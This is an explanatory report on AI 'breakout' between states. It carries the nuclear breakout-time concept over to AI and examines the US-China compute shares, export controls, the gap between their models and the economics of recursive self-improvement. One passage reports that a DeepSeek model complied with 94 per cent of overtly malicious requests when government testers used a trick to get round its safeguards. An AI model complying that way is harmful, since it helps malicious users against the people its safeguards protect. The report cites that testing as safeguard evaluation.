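# AI breakout between states: when a secret capability lead could be used before rivals can verify or respond

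## What is breakout, and when does a lead count as one?

In competition over artificial intelligence (AI), breakout occurs when a state, or a company within it, gains an AI advantage that it can use before rivals have detected, understood and countered it. Writers on the subject usually have the United States and China in mind. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it has a narrower meaning that governments have quantified for years.

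### The nuclear measure

Uranium becomes bomb material through enrichment, in which gas centrifuges raise the share of one isotope, uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium about 90 per cent. Breakout time is the time a state would need, starting today, to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, uses a planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, according to the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary. This is roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. Breakout time is shorter if the state has more or better centrifuges, or a larger or more enriched stock of uranium to feed into them.

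The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium to lengthen its breakout time. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges and some 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and American officials put its breakout time at 2 to 3 months. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the framework that preceded the final text, aimed to keep breakout time at one year or more for at least ten years. Iran would keep 6,104 centrifuges, enrich with only 5,060 of them, and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that both the centrifuge and stockpile limits were needed to push breakout time past a year. The longer breakout time was meant to give other states time to act.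 Asharq Al-Awsat reported that when American officials later discussed reviving the deal, they wanted the United States and its allies to have enough time to respond to an Iranian build-up.

The margin shrank after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. The Arms Control Association (2024) estimated that by early 2024 Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about a week and for five or six in a month. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Israel and the United States carried out air strikes that June and again from February 2026. The inspectors have left, and the Congressional Research Service now describes the state of the programme as unclear.

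The measure covered only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon. Building a working device takes further steps, which US intelligence estimated would take about a year when the negotiations ended. Iran could have done both at the same time, so the estimate for a finished weapon under the deal was also about one year. The time for the material later fell to days, but Aaj News' *US intelligence* (2026) reported in May 2026 that American analysts still estimated up to a year for a whole weapon. The one-year target also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service points out that the target took no account of a covert programme, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use covert plants.

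The inspectors have a clock of their own. In the 2001 edition of its glossary the IAEA listed target detection times for states that it had not yet cleared of undeclared nuclear work:

- one month for material that is ready for weapon use, such as highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium;
- three months for such material while it is still inside irradiated fuel;
- one year for low-enriched uranium and other material that needs more processing.

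The agency based these targets on conversion times, the time a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Conversion takes 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds, one to three months for irradiated fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. A state that starts from the metal could therefore finish its parts well within the one-month detection target. Even an alarm that comes on time may come only when the parts are finished and just transport and assembly remain.

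The strategist Fred Iklé had seen this gap decades earlier. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the violator also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. "Detecting violations is not enough", he wrote a year later, in an article that Roberts discussed in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. Among the consequences Iklé examined were military measures to restore the position the injured country would have held without an agreement. Neither the breakout figure nor the inspectors' targets include the time such measures take.

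### Open dashes, secret dashes and leads that break no rule

In the strict nuclear sense, breakout is an open dash, in which a state uses declared material in declared plants to move towards a weapon as fast as it can, knowing that inspectors will probably notice. A secret dash, or "sneak-out", uses undeclared plants. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, thought Washington was worrying about the wrong kind of dash, since all six states that the IAEA had caught breaking their commitments had worked in secret. Inspectors are good at watching the sites they know about, so a state that wants to cheat uses other sites. Carnegie Endowment (2015) also judged an open dash unlikely under the final deal with Iran, because Iran would expect inspectors to catch it quickly.

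A state can combine the two routes. Washington Institute analysts described how Iran could enrich uranium part of the way in a known plant and finish in a small hidden one. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging, hiding and sprinting, and note that a state may start by hiding and switch to a sprint once it fears exposure.

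AI currently fits neither pattern well, because no treaty limits how capable a system an American or Chinese company may build. A developer that pulls ahead has no agreement to violate or inspectors to deceive, and it may not have planned a dash at all. The closest match in Narang's scheme is hedging, in which a state builds up advanced capability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and puts off the decision to make a weapon. A rival cannot point to a violation, so it must judge from products and research papers when ordinary commerce has become a strategic threat.

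### Carrying the idea over to AI

The closest counterpart to centrifuges is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers train a model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a customer's question or to write code for its own developer. Analysts add up the compute of different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

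*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two AI powers, starts from the fact that training and inference compete for the same hardware. Chips that are serving customers are not available for research. A company with a large commercial fleet of chips could therefore turn much of it over to a dash for breakout without building anything new.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define AI breakout time as the time a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities or carry out certain AI activities, "likely in violation of agreements or monitoring". This definition suits the world they would like to see, in which states have agreed to halt frontier development and worry about cheating. To cover a world without an agreement, the definition has to make violations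 optional and move the end point from having a capability to being able to use it. Like a state that has enriched uranium but not yet a weapon, a state with a dangerous model may still have to find the weak points in a rival's networks or build the weapons that the model has designed.

AI breakout time therefore runs from when a state starts a dash for an advantage to when it has a usable lead, meaning a capability gap that lets it coerce or defeat a rival with losses it would accept. A usable lead requires less than the "decisive strategic advantage" in Barnett and Scher's glossary, which means world domination with no effective challenger, but much more than ranking first on test scores.

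The nuclear analogy is limited because the start and end of breakout are harder to define for AI. A nuclear breakout has a fairly definite start, when a state diverts material or reconfigures its centrifuges, and it ends when the state reaches the 25-kilogram threshold. AI has no agreed equivalent of that threshold, and where states have no agreement on AI, even the start is a matter of judgement. Analysts also cannot calculate AI capability from chips the way engineers calculate enriched uranium output from centrifuges. Any figure for AI breakout time is therefore less certain than the estimates for Iran.

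### The timing test

Three further intervals belong to the rival. Detection time runs from the start of the dash until the rival has evidence of it. Interpretation time is the further time it needs to establish what the evidence means. Response time is the time it then needs to decide on a counter and make it effective, whether the counter is a crash programme of its own, new defences or sabotage. Breakout occurs when

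**breakout time < detection time + interpretation time + response time.**

This is a way to sort the evidence, since facts about chip factories and facts about spy satellites bear on different terms. Nobody has published it as a theorem, and it cannot show by itself that breakout is likely.

Interpretation has its own entry because a suspicious sign rarely establishes what a state is doing. In nuclear inspections, when records and measurements don't match, the IAEA first registers a discrepancy. If the discrepancy involves enough material for a bomb, it becomes a possible anomaly, and the agency still has to rule out innocent explanations. The agency usually keeps the chance of a statistical false alarm to 5 per cent or less so that its staff don't spend their time investigating them. A new data centre with a large power supply is much harder to interpret than missing uranium, because thousands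 of harmless projects look the same from outside.

In a hypothetical case, State A begins a dash that will give it a usable lead after 9 months. State B needs 4 months to find evidence, 2 more to work out what the evidence means, and 6 to put a counter into effect, for a total of 12. A's lead therefore becomes usable 3 months before B's counter takes effect. Now suppose that B has better sources and has trained its analysts in advance, so it detects the dash after 2 months and understands it half a month later. The total drops to 8.5 months, and B's counter takes effect two weeks before A's lead is usable, although B has no extra chips and its response still takes 6 months. A three-week delay in B's cabinet would erase that margin. With its original detection and analysis times, B could also have acted in time by cutting its response to under 3 months or by stretching A's dash beyond 12.

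Adding up B's three intervals assumes that each begins when the one before it ends. In practice they would overlap, much as Iran could have worked on a warhead while it was still enriching uranium. A government can prepare defences before it is certain that it needs them, and may have prepared some years earlier. The simple sum would therefore overstate the danger. A may also think it is unobserved when B noticed in the first week, while B, unsure whether A has begun, may react to a breakout attempt that is not taking place.

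Breakout time can also shrink while both sides are keeping to an agreement. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to pause. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it cheats two years in, it needs only 5.74 months, because both sides have kept installing chips (compute doubles every six months in the model) and the same secret effort goes faster. The window for responding is this catch-up time minus the delay in putting a response into effect. In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold only while the window stays above 6.89 months. Below that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the parties gain from cooperating. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not an estimate of what either country could do. The direction of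 the effect is more credible than its size. As long as compute keeps growing, a warning system that is fast enough in the first year of a pause may be too slow in the third.

### What a lead would have to overcome

Both states in the main case have nuclear weapons, which limits what any lead could achieve. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. *Arms Control in a Cold War* (Lyons, 1961) gives the classic argument that if both sides' retaliatory forces are virtually invulnerable, an aggressor can expect drastic destruction however devastating its first strike, and so has little reason to attack. Strategic stability is the wider condition in which no major power sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to change the balance. An AI lead could upset this stability by putting a rival's retaliatory forces at risk, or by making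 the rival believe they soon will be, even if that belief is wrong. The main protection against a mistaken belief is verification, which means checking a rival's claims using evidence that does not depend on trusting the rival.

For breakout to happen between such powers, five things would have to be true: computing power is concentrated, a lead can grow fast, its holder can keep it secret, means of verification are weak, and the lead has a use that a nuclear-armed rival could not withstand. Concentration and fast growth shorten breakout time. Secrecy lengthens detection time, and weak verification lengthens interpretation time, because a government that cannot check a claim can only argue about it. Breakout time ends when the holder can put the lead to such a use, so if no such use exists, it has no end point, however large the lead becomes.

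## How concentrated is AI computing power, and how large are today's leads?

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to all available counts. Customs and production data compiled for the research institute Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which catalogued individual machines instead of shipments, put the United States at about 75 per cent and China at 15.

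Ownership is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By the same count, five American hyperscalers (companies with very large data-centre fleets) owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

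Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates these shares by starting from chip makers' revenue and assigning the chips to buyers using company disclosures and market research. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the median, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the error range. For the chips Google designs itself, the median is almost 4 million H100-equivalents and the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million. This unit compares chips by their rated speed, so it ignores differences in memory and software. A significant minority of chips belongs to owners who cannot be identified individually.

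The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two estimates of these, one from indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other from the number and size of sellers on China's grey market. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Adding the median to China's lawful stock gives roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 9 per cent of the world total, and the range implies a share of 7 to 13 per cent. Smuggling therefore accounts for most of the difference between the 5 per cent and 10 per cent figures.

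Companies that develop leading models often rent their chips, so who uses compute is a separate matter from who owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
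| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed how its capacity, measured in electrical power, has grown over time. It reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which the analysts converted into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a cross-check based on OpenAI's cloud spending, which gave a similar figure of 1.64 million chips. The Anthropic figure starts from an estimate of Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors in a memo.

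On these medians, one American developer used nearly as much compute as all of China had. The five together used less than a third of the world total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs advertising and recommendation systems, and a government could in principle redirect that compute.

### Why so few can scale

An AI chip depends on several industries, each with only a handful of firms at the leading edge. Nvidia, Google and a few others design the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, using lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory dies that sit next to the logic die and feed it data. Packaging then joins the memory and the logic die through thousands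 of very fine wires.

A shortage at any one of these steps limits how many finished chips can be made, however much money buyers have. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that even American AI companies could not get enough chips in May 2026.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, faces several of these limits at once. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the error range, the share would be only 6 per cent.

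Memory is the tightest constraint on Huawei's output of AI chips. Huawei built much of its recent output with foreign memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times the usable domestic supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent. The Chinese foundry SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, also fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. Huawei partly compensates by wiring more chips together, with 384 in one system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site.

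These limits may loosen in the 2030s. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that American controls had pushed Beijing into a state-led effort to build almost the whole supply chain at home. He cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though commercial use is probably years away (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

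### Export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed the policy in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's older-generation H200 chip. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists conditions including testing by a third party in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

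Nvidia and AMD had applied to send 3.44 million chips to China, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000, according to records released by a House committee and reported in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 on paper, so the approvals came to roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026. Granting the full request would have had a much larger effect, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

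China received far fewer chips than Washington approved, partly because Beijing was holding them back to favour domestic suppliers. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still booked $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China, and gave no reason.

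The day before, the Commerce Department had also moved to restrict Chinese companies' rental of American chips in foreign data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on chips rented this way in Southeast Asia. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) describes the new rule as a ban on advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, while HeadTopics describes only a licence requirement for renting out larger amounts of compute. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures.

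Neither the smuggling estimate nor the figure for Chinese ownership includes computing power that Chinese developers rent abroad. These developers have therefore had more compute than the two figures show, and the new rule will do the most harm to those that relied on renting.

### What a national project would add

A government that wanted to shorten its breakout time could put private chips under one programme. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what the United States could achieve by the end of 2027 if it started such a programme and spent the same share of national income on it as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Apollo's peak of 0.8 per cent of GDP would be about $244 billion a year.

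Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate, followed by a training run of 100 days, gives:

**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 100 days in seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP**

The 0.8 is the share of the budget that goes on hardware, and the 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar. The 0.4 is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in large training runs. The final 2 reflects a switch to less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.

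Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's American sales, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption. They judged this feasible because energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

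The whole effort would bring training runs of this size forward by about two years. Roughly one of those years would come from pooling alone, which Berg and Ho thought would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five. They note that the estimate could be too high for several reasons. A war over Taiwan might cut off the supply of chips, and a sudden surge in demand would raise prices. Developers also do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and these take time however many chips are available.

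Private spending has overtaken the estimate's budget since 2025. The four largest American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, which is more than two and a half times the Apollo figure. Nvidia's output for that year comes close to the 27 million H100-equivalents in the projection. A national project today would add more through its power to reassign companies' existing chips than through its budget.

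Pooling could matter even more for China, whose smaller stock of chips is spread over many companies. At the end of 2025 that whole stock was about the size of OpenAI's fleet, but OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve customers. On these median estimates, Beijing would have had about twice OpenAI's research compute if it had put every chip in the country to work on research. In practice it could not have come close, because the stock mixes Huawei and Nvidia chips that are hard to combine in one training run, and Chinese businesses depend on the chips for daily work. But a national share of 10 per cent does not by itself rule out a Chinese dash.

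### The gap between models

Analysts usually measure a lead in models by the number of months between the first American model to reach a given level and the first Chinese model to match it. In April 2026, Chan put the Chinese lag at "several months or more", citing tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks that a model carries out on its own. A month later Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, put it at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Both figures are summary judgements without an error range. They agree on the order of magnitude, and neither supports a claim that China is years behind or has caught up.

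The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, behind closed ones has largely reflected China's lag behind the United States, because most top American models are closed while many of the best Chinese ones are open. But Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to keep their best models proprietary. If so, the open-weight lag would start to overstate how far behind China is.

Some government tests that people cite in this debate measure models' safeguards, not how many months separate their abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

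A lead in one field can also be larger than the average lead across many tests. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser, using the model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. For breakout, a few months' lead in finding such vulnerabilities could matter more than a longer lead in mathematics.

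### Why leads shrink, and whether compute can preserve them

Developers lose part of their lead when they publish, because a paper that explains a better training method saves competitors the work of finding it. They also lose some when researchers change employers and take with them the practical knowledge that papers leave out. Chinese laboratories both use published research and contribute to it. Chan points to their published innovations, which American researchers recognise as genuine, and to the large share of Chinese researchers at the leading AI conferences.

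Much of that work reduces the computing power or memory that models need. In a mixture-of-experts design, only part of the model is active for each piece of text, so a large model can run with as little computation as a smaller one. DeepSeek has reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to the others, and its competitor Z.ai has adopted the technique. Chinese developers also store weights as less precise numbers, which saves memory but can reduce quality if the precision is too low.

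Distillation is a more direct method, in which a developer sends a rival's model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but argues that distillation improves a model only up to a point and cannot fully explain China's progress. Stealing a model's weights would give a rival more than distillation does, because the rival would have the finished model at once.

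Anthropic argues that compute can make a lead last despite all this. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take chips, so the side with more compute should also make more of the discoveries. Anthropic contends that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed off smuggling, offshore rental and distillation. It has a commercial interest in recommending these measures, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors. Chan, looking at the same record, instead stresses that Chinese laboratories still trail closely after more than three years of controls, and that the controls may speed up China's own chip industry in the long run.

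A rough calculation helps to separate the two readings. The United States has about seven times China's compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the amount of new AI compute sold worldwide multiplies by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals about two years. If models' capabilities depended only on national compute, Chinese models would be about two years behind, close to the upper end of Anthropic's range. The actual lag is several months, so something other than national compute is making up most of the difference.

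If Chinese developers have limited the gap mainly through distillation and access to restricted chips, closing those routes should widen it, as Anthropic predicts. If they have relied mainly on efficient design and open research, or if American companies use much of their extra compute to serve customers, the gap should stay roughly where it is. We can't yet tell which explanation is right from the current evidence. The November rule on foreign data centres is a partial test because it removes one of the routes without affecting Chinese research. A widening gap over the next year or two would support Anthropic's explanation.

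All of these lags measure how long Chinese developers take to match what American developers have released. They compare only models that outsiders can use or test, so a more capable model that a company kept in-house would not appear in them. Because distillation depends on access to the rival's model, a developer that stopped releasing its best models would both hide its lead and close off one of the main ways others have been catching up.

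## How quickly could a small lead become a large one?

A developer that keeps its best model in-house can use that model to help build the next one. AI researchers write code, run experiments and decide what to try next, and AI systems already do part of this work. If a system finds a better training method, the developer can train a more capable successor on the same chips, and that successor can take on more of the research or do it better. Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason to think that a lead of a few months could become a large one.

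In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement", because some writers use it for any help that AI gives to AI research and others only for full automation. They ask instead whether progress would keep speeding up if the developer stopped adding researchers and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

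### Why the loop could speed up or fade

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine the case where AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Because training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, the chips that trained such a model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards. Those copies may do the work of a smaller number of researchers. If an early system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of a few thousand experts.

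Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving about every six months. They roughly estimated that fully automating AI research might at first cut that halving time to a month or two. After that, each improvement would speed up research by allowing more AI researchers to run, but later improvements would take more work because the easy ones would be found first.

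Analysts describe this with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies:

**dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if new ideas get harder to find as A rises. When AI systems do all the research on fixed chips, R grows in step with A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives the growth rate of A:

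**(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(λ−β)**

As software improves, its growth rate therefore rises if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant, making growth exponential, if r is exactly 1. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, and is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. The rows for 0.7 and 3 follow Eth and Davidson's examples.

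| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Second to fifth doublings (days) | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 days |
| 1 | the same | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | about 73 days |

With r at 3, the equation reaches infinity in under three months. Nobody expects that, since r must fall as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but we don't know how far away those limits are. With r at 0.7, the loop is too weak to sustain itself and progress gradually slows, but the developer still gets a 32-fold improvement in ten months.

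### Estimates of r

Analysts can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, the central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. These figures mostly leave out improvements developers make after the main training run and abilities that earlier systems lacked. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4.

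Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central values above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but they distrust the underlying data. They estimated research effort by counting published papers. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields that are used in language models, such as residual connections from computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

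Their second method uses OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers. If progress is steady, r equals the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs, with each input weighted by its share of the budget:

**r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96**

Software efficiency tripled each year, which is growth of 1.1 in natural logarithms. On the same scale, compute grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85, and compute took about two-thirds of the budget. The result is too close to 1 to be conclusive, and it ignores research done outside OpenAI.

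Later evidence is no firmer. One reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) objected that half the inputs to one of its main estimates came from guesses by five laboratory employees.

### Experiments need chips

All these estimates come from years when developers were adding compute very fast. In the loop with fixed chips, AI labour multiplies while the compute available for experiments stays fixed. This could matter a great deal, because developers use much more compute for experiments than for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent.

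Ho and Whitfill show that the outcome depends heavily on whether labour can replace experiments. If research needs both and neither can replace the other, the supply of compute limits progress, and the loop fails whatever the value of r. In a milder version, extra labour still helps, but less than extra labour and compute together. The effective value of r is then (1 − 0.67) × r, about a third of the original. This lowers the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.32, and all of Ho and Whitfill's other estimates are also below 1.

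Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction, to between 0.5 and 2, because they think AI researchers could get around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for a given kind of experiment, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A large AI workforce could also check each experiment for errors beforehand and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

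The disagreement is mostly about whether small experiments can identify the training methods that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that training methods have improved by about 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5 times at small scale. If good methods help only in large runs, small experiments will miss them. But developers may have found methods suited to large scale simply because they had the chips to use them and so went looking for them. An attempt to measure directly how well labour substitutes for compute was inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover, which would be a much better test than more calculations from the same historical data.

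A government that pooled its companies' chips would ease the shortage, but it could do so only once.

Training time also limits the loop. The largest training runs take months, and a model cannot help with research until its own training is finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that if each round takes at least some minimum time, progress can be faster than exponential but cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per round. But Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency, they could make a run three times shorter and still use ten times as much effective compute.

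Breakout requires only a finite lead, so the case of infinite growth hardly matters. The number of rounds of improvement that fit into the dash matters more. If each round takes three months, a nine-month dash has time for only three, so each must bring a large gain to turn a small lead into a large one.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies that sell it. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated a gain of about four times in the system card for Mythos Preview, the technical report published with the model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high. They also cite *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many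 lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reports there that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

Lines of code are a weak measure because a longer program may not contain better ideas. The comparison of decisions is more relevant to the loop, but Anthropic ran it on its own staff and models.

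OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. In a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on these agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $150 in early July and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but not how much faster the research goes.

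Tests that measure research results have produced mixed evidence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic project in which models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, against 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar 5 to 7 days. In METR's test, six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Contributors to a public contest had already made that training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. METR roughly estimated that people needed 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further one per cent improvement, and that they spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

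The two tests differ in how much room for improvement was left. Agents may do well on a fresh problem with a clear score and poorly on one that skilled people have already optimized. If so, AI would speed up research in spurts, each ending when the easy gains ran out. Cunningham and colleagues explain why with a simple case in which training consists of two necessary processes and AI can improve only one. If each uses half the compute and AI reduces one's share to zero, total compute only halves, and the gains then stop until someone improves the other process.

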